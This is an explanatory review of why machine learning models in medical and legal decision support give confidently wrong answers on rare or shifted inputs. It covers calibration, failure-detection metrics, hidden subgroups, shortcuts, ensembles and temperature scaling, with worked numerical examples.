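# Predicting silent failures of machine learning models on edge cases in high-stakes decision support

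## What a silent failure is and how warnings are measured

People now use machine learning models for advice on diagnoses, treatments and legal questions. These models learn rules from past examples, and their advice usually comes with a number or phrase indicating confidence. A silent failure is a wrong output given with high confidence, so the person receiving it has no signal that the case needs a closer look. Silent failures are most worrying on edge cases, which are inputs that are rare or unlike most of the training examples.

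RT Medical, a radiology software company, recounts an example from a report by the Italian cardiologist Fulvio Cacciapuoti and colleagues. An 81-year-old man had just received a pacemaker on his left side, and software that reads chest X-rays marked a pneumothorax, a leak of air between the lung and chest wall, at the top of his right lung. Pneumothorax follows 1% to 2% of pacemaker implants, but it appears on the side where the needle went in. The software received only the image, so the operation could not affect its output. The clinicians doubted the mark because they knew about the operation, but they ordered more imaging anyway and found no pneumothorax. Nothing in the account indicates that the software gave a warning with the mark.

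Other errors reach patient records and court filings. Fortune (2025) reported that factual errors from an AI tool in Britain's National Health Service entered a patient's record, although a clinician must first review the output of such tools. In the best-known legal example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York attorney filed a brief citing six nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT.

Current models still fail in this way. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, mostly from orthopaedics and radiology. A surgeon and a panel of nineteen physicians graded the 224 answers against what had happened to each patient, and passed 47 of them (21%). The failing answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed the same second fracture. Clinicians had picked each case because it contained a feature they expected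 the models to get wrong, so the 21% pass rate is not an estimate of everyday performance. The systems also tended to give a misleading patient history more weight than a correct image, so supplying missing context, which seems the natural fix in the pacemaker case, can cause new errors.

Some papers use "silent failure" more broadly. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) counts a failure as silent when no monitoring signal of any kind distinguishes it from normal operation, and classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. Incidents usually become public through harm or a lawsuit, so that share is a poor guide to AI systems in general. The narrower sense concerns the confidence attached to a single output, and its advantage is that researchers can measure it case by case.

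### Kinds of edge case

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, reproduced several kinds of edge case. To simulate a rare subgroup, they held two subtypes of skin lesion out of the training data, then had the classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) label those lesions benign or malignant. To simulate a change of site or equipment, they tested on images from a hospital whose images were not used in training. Some malignant lesions from that hospital were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. They resembled the benign training examples, and the classifier labeled them benign with high confidence. The researchers also corrupted images with blur, noise or altered brightness, and found that brightening alone could make a malignant lesion look benign.

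An unknown class is a more severe problem because the right answer is not among the model's options. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives a picture of a meerkat. A diagnostic model has the same problem with a disease that is not on its list.

The pacemaker case belongs to a fifth kind, missing information. The X-ray itself may have been quite ordinary. The case was unusual because of a fact that no inspection of the image alone could have revealed.

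Researchers call any difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on a distribution shift. Some shifts are easy to foresee. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes an NHS service whose AI does not assess patients under 18, ulcerated lesions, lesions wider than 2.3 cm, skin under tattoos or scars, or the palms and soles. Staff can apply this written list of edge cases before the model runs. A list like this can't cover a change nobody has noticed, such as a new scanner setting.

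Edge cases and errors overlap only in part. A model gets many unusual cases right, and it also gets some perfectly ordinary ones wrong.

### The four outcomes of a warning

A warning system needs a confidence score, which is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Clinicians already see such scores. The software in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* draws a coloured box on the X-ray and prints a score from 1 to 100 beside it. To turn a score into a warning, someone has to choose a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the system abstains, meaning it withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person. Each case then has one of four outcomes, because the prediction is either right or wrong and the system either shows it or withholds it.

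| | Score at or above the threshold (system answers) | Score below the threshold (system abstains) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | Useful answer | False alarm |
| Prediction wrong | Silent failure | Flagged failure |

The research papers use less helpful names for these cells. Jaeger and colleagues call a silent failure a "false positive" because they treat a correct prediction as the thing to detect, while Bungert and colleagues call it a "false negative" because they are trying to detect errors.

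A flagged failure can still do harm, because a good score makes it possible to catch an error but a person still has to act on it. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists carried out 920 reviews with AI assistance, 312 of them on slides that contained carcinoma. They missed the diagnosis 35 times, and in 19 of those the model was wrong too. The 19 shared errors came from only six cases, and they occurred even though all six had low confidence scores.

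At a given threshold, a system's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if higher scores go with fewer errors, it also lowers selective risk. A system that answers 5,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 2%.

### Three properties of a confidence score

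Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove right. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it:

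ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Many commercial scores are not probabilities but are easily mistaken for them. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested a chest X-ray product that scores its findings up to 10. When the product reported a pneumothorax with the top score, it was right 30% of the time. Only 2% of the patients had a pneumothorax, so the score was informative, but a clinician who read "10 out of 10" as near certainty would have greatly overestimated the chance of one.

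Failure detection means using a confidence score to separate wrong predictions from right ones. Only the order of the scores matters. The standard measure, failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right prediction outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jaeger and colleagues point out that abstention requires this ranking but not calibration. A hospital can use a set of test cases to pick a threshold so that, say, at most 5% of the answers scoring above it are wrong, even if the scores don't match the actual probabilities of being right.

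Out-of-distribution detection means judging whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Researchers often justify it as a way to catch errors, but then grade detectors on whether they spot unfamiliar inputs, regardless of whether the classifier got them wrong. Jaeger and colleagues object that this grading rewards a detector for accepting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They add that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary when inputs change gradually. Their criticism seems right when the classifier's errors can be counted. When the true answers are unknown, as they often are in live use, unfamiliarity may be all anyone can check.

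### A worked example

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases, of which 9,900 are common and 100 are unusual. It gets 97% of the common cases right and 60% of the unusual ones, but its confidence score is 97% every time.

The model makes 297 errors on the common cases and 40 on the unusual ones, 337 in all, so its overall accuracy is 96.63%. Its stated confidence differs from that by 0.37 points, and an evaluator who looked only at the expected calibration error would call the model excellent. On the unusual cases the gap is 37 points, but these cases are 1% of the total, so they barely change the average.

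The constant score also can't help detect failures, because it gives no reason to doubt one prediction more than another. The table compares it with two invented alternatives for the same model and the same 337 errors.

| Confidence score | Expected calibration error | Failure-detection AUROC | AUROC for telling common from unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% on every case | 0.37 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
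| 97% on common cases, 60% on unusual ones | 0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 60% on right predictions, 40% on wrong ones | 40 points | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The score in the middle row is perfectly calibrated and picks out every unusual case, but it is a weak failure detector. If the system abstains on the 100 unusual cases, 297 of the 337 errors remain silent failures, and 60 of the 100 abstentions are false alarms. Selective risk falls only from 3.37% to 3%. Bungert and colleagues point out more generally that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many silent failures. The score in the bottom row is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 50% would catch every error.

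The middle score still has some value because it removes a 40% chance of a confident wrong answer for patients with unusual conditions. The size of that gain depends on whose risk one measures.

### One number for all thresholds

Developers who compare scores often don't know which threshold a hospital will choose, so they want a measure that covers all thresholds. Failure-detection AUROC does, but it ignores how accurate the classifier is. Some confidence methods change how the classifier trains, and they could raise the AUROC by adding new errors that are easy to spot.

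Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which reflects both accuracy and ranking. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example of 20 predictions to show a flaw in AURC. (Jaeger co-wrote this correction to the earlier advice.) Selective risk divides the errors by the number of answered cases, which is small at low coverage. If the most confident prediction is wrong and the next two are right, selective risk is 100% after one case, 50% after two and 33% after three. These early values keep the average high. Three invented rankings of 20 predictions, with rank 1 the most confident, show the effect.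 The last column gives the replacement measure, AUGRC.

| Ranks of the wrong predictions | Accuracy | Failure-detection AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 18.2% | 5.25% |
| 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 7.2% | 5.25% |
| 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 11.6% | 8.25% |

The ranking in the bottom row has worse accuracy and AUROC than the ranking in the top row, but a better AURC.

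Every error above the threshold is equally silent, so the fear of very confident errors is a weak reason to penalize them more heavily. The extra weight comes from thresholds at which the system would answer only one case in twenty, and few hospitals would buy such a system. On a standard set of everyday photographs, Traub and colleagues found that AURC ranked the worse of two methods higher because of a handful of confident errors, and that the pictures behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

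Their repair is to divide by all cases instead of the answered ones. The result, generalized risk, is the share of all cases that the system both answers and gets wrong. In the earlier illustration, with 100 errors among 5,000 answers out of 10,000 cases, selective risk is 2% and generalized risk is 1%. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC, is the rate of silent failures averaged over all levels of coverage. For test sets of realistic size it follows from two familiar quantities:

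AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

AUROC here measures how well a confidence score separates a model's errors from its correct predictions. Better accuracy or better ranking always lowers AUGRC, and a random score gives an AUGRC of half the error rate. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

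In the 10,000-case example, the constant score has an AUGRC of 1.69%, the score that singles out the unusual cases has 1.50%, and a perfect ranking would reach 0.06%. Removing every silent failure among the unusual patients improves AUGRC by less than 0.2 percentage points because it is an average over all cases. To see what happens on edge cases, an evaluator has to compute the figures for each group separately. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested the software on one group alone, X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The test covered 114 halves of the chest with a pneumothorax and 340 without, as established by CT scans.

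## Why models are confidently wrong on rare inputs

A silent failure combines a wrong answer with high confidence, and each needs its own explanation. A model that has seen few examples of a disease will probably misjudge it, but it could in principle report low confidence when it does. Most classifiers have no separate step for estimating confidence. The network computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the answer, and that probability, called the softmax confidence, is used as the confidence score. Anything that pushes the network strongly toward the wrong class therefore also raises its confidence score. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) argues that standard networks have no mechanism for quantifying their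 own uncertainty, and that larger models and data sets reduce the problem without removing it.

### Training on the average

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a penalty based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.03 at 97%, 0.11 at 90% and 1.11 at 33%. Suppose the training data consist of 9,900 common cases and 100 unusual ones. A change that raises the probability of the right answer from 97% to 98% on every common case cuts the total penalty by about 102. If the same change lowers that probability from 90% to 33% on every unusual case, it adds about 100. The average loss still falls, so training favors the change.

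A large network can often avoid this trade-off by fitting both groups. It then gets all 100 unusual training cases right, but 100 examples may still be too few to predict the next unusual patient reliably.

The training penalty also explains some of the confidence. It keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 100%, so training continues to widen the gaps between class scores even after the model classifies every training example correctly. The output doesn't show how many training examples support a prediction, and a pattern that appeared five times in training can get the same 99% probability as one that appeared five thousand times.

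Developers can give a rare group more weight in the average, but first they have to know that the group exists.

### Hidden subgroups

A single label often covers cases that look quite different. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examines a model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model's AUROC (the chance that it scores an X-ray with pneumothorax above one without it) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on untreated patients, who were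 in more danger.

The same researchers examined a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all the fractures but, by these percentages, about seven of the twelve the model missed.

Errors can have causes other than rarity. On X-rays of arms and legs, metal hardware was the least common of three abnormalities but the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease was the most common, but its AUROC was 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so adding more examples labeled the same way would have repeated the labeling errors.

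Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured errors, not confidence, but the chest-drain case suggests how a model can be confidently wrong. If a missing drain lowers the model's probability of pneumothorax, it raises the probability of "no pneumothorax" by the same amount, and a patient who needs treatment gets a falsely reassuring result.

They also tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering X-rays according to the network's internal features. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, the method found no useful separation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason that clustering can miss subgroups. Training pushes networks to ignore differences in how a machine took the image, so subgroups that differ in this way may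 not form clusters.

Newer training methods can minimize the loss on the worst-off group instead of the average loss. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that these methods typically assume developers can identify the groups, but that the groups in developers' records often don't match the ones that matter clinically.

### Shortcuts

A chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built training sets full of shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a typical training set. The 408 COVID-positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital system. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters marking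 left and right, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

Models trained on these images did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to find out why. Swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image changed the models' output more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, where it tended to appear in the positive images, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Simpler models, including a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability), showed the same drop on X-rays from the new hospitals.

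When a cue never fails during training, a model can learn to assign a very high probability whenever the cue is present, and nothing in that training would lower the probability at a hospital where the cue doesn't predict the outcome.

Testing at another hospital can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in the same way in both places, a model can use it and still pass the test at the other hospital.

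Later work traced part of the problem to how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a widely available collection that computer scientists assembled, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals curated. Those three may still have other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues had also trained models on positive and negative X-rays from one Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts, but those models also did poorly on X-rays from elsewhere.

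The hospital's signature is also present in newer and much larger models. Pathology foundation models are general-purpose networks trained on images of tissue slides and then adapted to specific tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested ten and found that all of them strongly encoded the hospital a slide came from. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, the errors traced back to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from nine of the ten models.

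Further training can remove much of this signature. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, used a robustness index that rises toward 1 as a model's internal representations group images by tissue type rather than by hospital. Their method raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. In one model, images from five hospitals clustered by hospital before the extra training and by the presence of cancer afterward, even though the training used no images from those hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains for every model tested, with the index levelling off near 0.9.

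However, better features did not reliably make the models' confidence better calibrated. In Filiot and colleagues' results, calibration error fell for five of the ten models and rose for the other five.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data don't fully explain these failures. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Nothing in the data favors one of these models over another, so chance decides which one the developer gets.

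In one experiment, researchers took a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and ran its last stage of training ten times, changing only the random starting values. The ten versions' AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

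The calibration results matter more for silent failures. Two of the ten versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Testing either version on the familiar cameras would not have shown how far to trust its probabilities on the fifth. Thresholds can also fail to work in a new setting, as happened with chest X-ray software at a new hospital.

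A similar test on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Ten versions of the model differed in accuracy by more than chance would suggest on only one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues called that analysis exploratory. The effect was much clearer in a standard classifier of everyday photographs. Across 50 versions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on normal photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

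Because of underspecification, retrained copies of a model can disagree on a case, and this disagreement may warn that the prediction is unreliable. Agreement is less informative because models can make the same error, as language models often do.

### Confidence far from the training data

In one common family of networks, high confidence on very strange inputs follows mathematically from the design. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

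A straight path leading away from the training data eventually crosses its last boundary and stays in one region from then on. Beyond that point, the gap between two class scores grows in proportion to the distance travelled, unless both scores happen to change at exactly the same rate. With two classes, softmax turns the gap into a confidence:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

Suppose the gap at distance t is 0.5t.

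| Distance t | Gap between the scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The input at t = 20 is farther out than the one at t = 2 but contains no better evidence for the predicted class. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% with distance along almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

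Temperature scaling, a common correction that softens the probabilities by dividing all the scores by a constant, doesn't solve the problem. With a constant of 2, the model in the table still reaches 0.99995, but at t = 40 instead of t = 20. Abstaining when confidence is low misses these inputs because the model's confidence on them is high. The overconfidence depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to training examples, approaches an even split between the classes far from the data.

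Combining several ReLU networks does not solve the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extended the analysis to several uncertainty measures that use multiple networks, and found that they also settle at fixed values far from the training data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà had earlier shown the effect on hospital records in *Trust Issues* (2020). They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a data error might. Most models became more confident as the corruption grew, and using their uncertainty to pick out the corrupted records worked worse than guessing.

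Later research narrowed the scope of the 2018 result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that a single layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, keeps the output bounded however far an input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to minimize squared error, and experiments on ordinary-sized networks supported it. But a bounded output can still be overconfident. For example, if the gap between a classifier's scores stops growing at 10, its confidence can reach 0.99995.

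*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite tendency. Across eight image and text data sets, predictions usually moved toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed terms determined more of the output. For a classifier, the constant was close to the overall class frequencies in the training data. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to cause errors.

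The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of input. Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, which pixel values cannot do, while Kang and colleagues used changes such as noise, rotation and sketches in place of photographs. Kang and colleagues' finding is probably the better guide for realistic images, but the constant prediction it describes is cautious only when the classes are fairly balanced. If 98% of the training patients have no pneumothorax, a model that falls back on class frequencies will be 98% confident that an unusual X-ray shows none.

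### Rare cases that look ordinary

Hein's theorem concerns distant inputs, but many clinical edge cases lie close to ordinary ones. Ulmer and colleagues tested such cases by leaving whole groups of patients out of training, such as people with epilepsy or kidney failure, then checking whether the models' uncertainty distinguished them from other patients. In the Boston hospital data, it did so only for newborns. The other groups differed from the remaining patients on many measurements, but their data appeared to overlap. When emergency admissions were left out, the models' uncertainty barely distinguished them from other patients, even though the models predicted their deaths less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients in general.

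Bungert and colleagues found malignant skin lesions labeled benign, and these also resembled familiar examples. In such cases the model is confident because it is applying a rule that works well for similar patients.

### Blind spots in intensive-care models

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) constructed rare cases to look for blind spots in models. They mainly studied models that use the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The main training set contained 21,139 stays, of which 13.2% ended in death.

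Most of the test cases started from the records of five real patients who had survived with healthy vital signs. The researchers replaced one, two or six vital signs with dangerously high or low values for the full 48 hours, staying within the range seen in real patients. They also built cases with different scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye, verbal and motor responses. For another 12 cases, they repeatedly adjusted healthy records in the direction that most increased one model's error, which produced patients who got steadily worse. In total, they built 177,507 cases. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, and the researchers labeled the rest using published ranges for vital signs.

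The detailed comparison covered three models: a logistic regression on summary statistics such as each vital sign's average and maximum; an LSTM, a neural network that reads the record hour by hour; and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them. The table gives the share or number of dangerous cases each model recognized.

| Synthetic test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
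|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign worsening (9 cases) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Three vital signs worsening (3 cases) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Overall, the models missed about 66% of the dangerous conditions, many of them silently. For abnormally fast breathing, the channel-wise LSTM gave an average death risk of 5%, far below its alert threshold of 22%. This was also below the 13.2% death rate in the training data, so the model was treating the patient as healthy because of the other vital signs, rather than falling back on class frequencies, the behavior Kang and colleagues describe. Inside the ordinary LSTM, most units hardly reacted when blood glucose or diastolic blood pressure changed.

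The study's test cases are variations on a handful of records, and a label of "death" meant that the vital signs were dangerous, not that anyone had died. The study therefore can't support the claim in Virginia Tech's announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, that the 66% is the share of critical injuries in hospitals that would go unnoticed. The direction of the scores is more convincing evidence, since it doesn't depend on the labels. When the researchers raised six vital signs into their high danger zones together, the logistic regression's risk estimate fell in every case.

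Other types of model also had gaps. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, responded to both high and low systolic blood pressure but missed very slow breathing and high fever. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing, and two other tree-based methods responded little to anything. In a separate breast cancer survival test, a small neural network raised no alert at any tumor size when nothing else changed, but it recognized at least 90% of cases when tumor size, lymph nodes and grade were all at their worst.

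Pias and colleagues also retrained models with extra synthetic cases of patients who died, or with more weight on the real ones, and neither helped much. This only partly tests the average-loss explanation, because the changes gave more influence to deaths in general, not to the rare vital signs that the models had missed. Most training values were near the middle of the normal range, and reweighting cannot add extreme values that the records lack.

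Logistic regression, the simplest of the three main models, did best on the coma-scale cases. It gave every severe injury a death risk of at least 30% and kept the risk low for mild ones, while the channel-wise LSTM put the risk near zero for 15 severe combinations. Logistic regression suits the coma scale because a lower score is always worse, and the model's output can only rise or only fall as an input increases. Temperature and blood pressure are dangerous when too high or too low, and the model can treat only one of those extremes as dangerous. Its coefficients were negative for 13 of the 17 measurements, which largely explains why its risk estimate fell when several vital signs rose together.

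## Output probabilities as a warning

The easiest warning to obtain is the set of probabilities that a classifier already produces. These can be badly wrong on unusual cases, but less confident predictions still tend to be wrong more often, so the probabilities can help decide which cases a person should check.

### Softmax confidence, margin and entropy

Softmax turns a classifier's raw class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

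probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier chooses between pneumonia, heart failure and neither, and scores them 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, so the classifier answers "pneumonia" with a softmax confidence of 70.5%.

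Two other confidence scores use the same output. The margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores, and a small margin means that another class nearly won. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1.10 when three classes share it equally, so higher entropy means more doubt.

| | Raw scores | Softmax confidence | Margin | Entropy |
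|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | 3, 2, 0 | 70.5% | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| X-ray B | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 69.1% | 1.5 | 0.83 |

Softmax confidence and entropy both rank X-ray B as more doubtful, but the margin ranks X-ray A as more doubtful because its second most likely class is closer in probability to pneumonia. With only two classes, the three measures always give the same order, because each depends only on the gap between the two raw scores.

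The choice of confidence score rarely matters much. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared softmax confidence and entropy for one network on 10,000 small everyday photographs, and both had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.923. A sign of disease that doesn't affect a model's raw scores can't affect any confidence score computed from them.

### Temperature scaling

In temperature scaling, developers divide the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, chosen to make the probabilities fit best on cases with known answers. The table shows an invented two-class model before and after scaling with a temperature of 2. Before scaling, the model is overconfident on three equally large groups of cases.

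| Gap between raw scores | Confidence before | Confidence after | Predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The expected calibration error falls from 12 points to 0, while the order of the cases and the failure-detection AUROC stay the same. A hospital that sends the most doubtful third of cases to a doctor would send the same patients as before. But a hospital with a fixed threshold of 80% would now send two thirds of its cases instead of one third.

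Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated the reverse by compressing a well-calibrated model's confidence into the range from 90% to 100%. Its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.45, while its AUROC stayed at 0.82.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. At a temperature of 0.5, X-ray B reaches 90.9% confidence and overtakes X-ray A, which has 87.9%. The effect was tiny in Kalita and Singh's (2026) *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, where temperature scaling changed the average AUROC by no more than 0.001 on any of four image data sets.

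### Ensembles and dropout

Rescaling one prediction adds no new evidence about which cases are doubtful, so researchers have tried collecting several predictions for each case. In a deep ensemble, developers separately train several networks with the same design on the same data, varying the random starting values and the order of the examples. They then average the networks' probabilities to get the prediction.

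Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the same network several times and averages the predictions.

Both methods provide two signals: how unsure the individual predictions are, and how much they differ from one another. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, relate the two with an identity:

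entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

Three invented cases show how this works for ten networks that estimate the probability of a disease.

| Networks' estimates | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Five say 99%, five say 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All say 1% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

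Researchers call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, or doubt that comes from the case itself, such as a blurred image. They call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, or doubt that more data could reduce. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a user should be unsure both when every network's prediction is uncertain and when the networks confidently disagree. If the patient in the bottom row has the disease, the ensemble fails silently, and neither measure indicates the error.

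An ensemble varies the training run, so disagreement among its members can reflect uncertainty about which of several equally good models the developer happened to get. Monte Carlo dropout varies which units take part in each prediction, but all its predictions come from one training run. Neither method compares an input with the training examples. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests both on engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble can detect an unfamiliar input only if its members respond to it differently.

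### Why the networks can share an error

Networks in an ensemble learn from the same examples, labels and shortcuts. If they all learn to look for a chest drain instead of the pneumothorax, they may all confidently miss the pneumothorax in an untreated patient who has no drain.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrated a shared error in an ensemble of networks trained on artificial data. The data followed a curve that oscillated rapidly in one region and was smooth elsewhere. Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting complicated patterns, kept the networks from following the oscillations. They missed the curve in much the same way, so their predictions differed little. The misfit was instead counted as noise in the data, although that region had almost no noise.

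A deep ensemble also doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from training on one particular sample of patients. That uncertainty may be fairly small. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that randomness in training caused more variation than the choice of examples across several tasks. Even resampling patients from the same hospital wouldn't remove a shortcut present in all its records.

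How much an ensemble's members disagree depends on the type of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process linked data, such as readings from connected road sensors. Separately trained copies had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing under distribution shift even as their errors grew.

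Disagreement among ensemble members can also depend on settings unrelated to the evidence. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a simplified model with too little data to determine a single answer. In this model, doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the variance among the members' predictions, even with the same data.

These problems are reasons not to use disagreement by itself. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members and measured how many errors a reviewer would find by checking the most doubtful 10% of cases. Ranking cases by disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking them by the entropy of the average prediction. A score that used both the average and the spread improved on entropy by at most 3.7 points.

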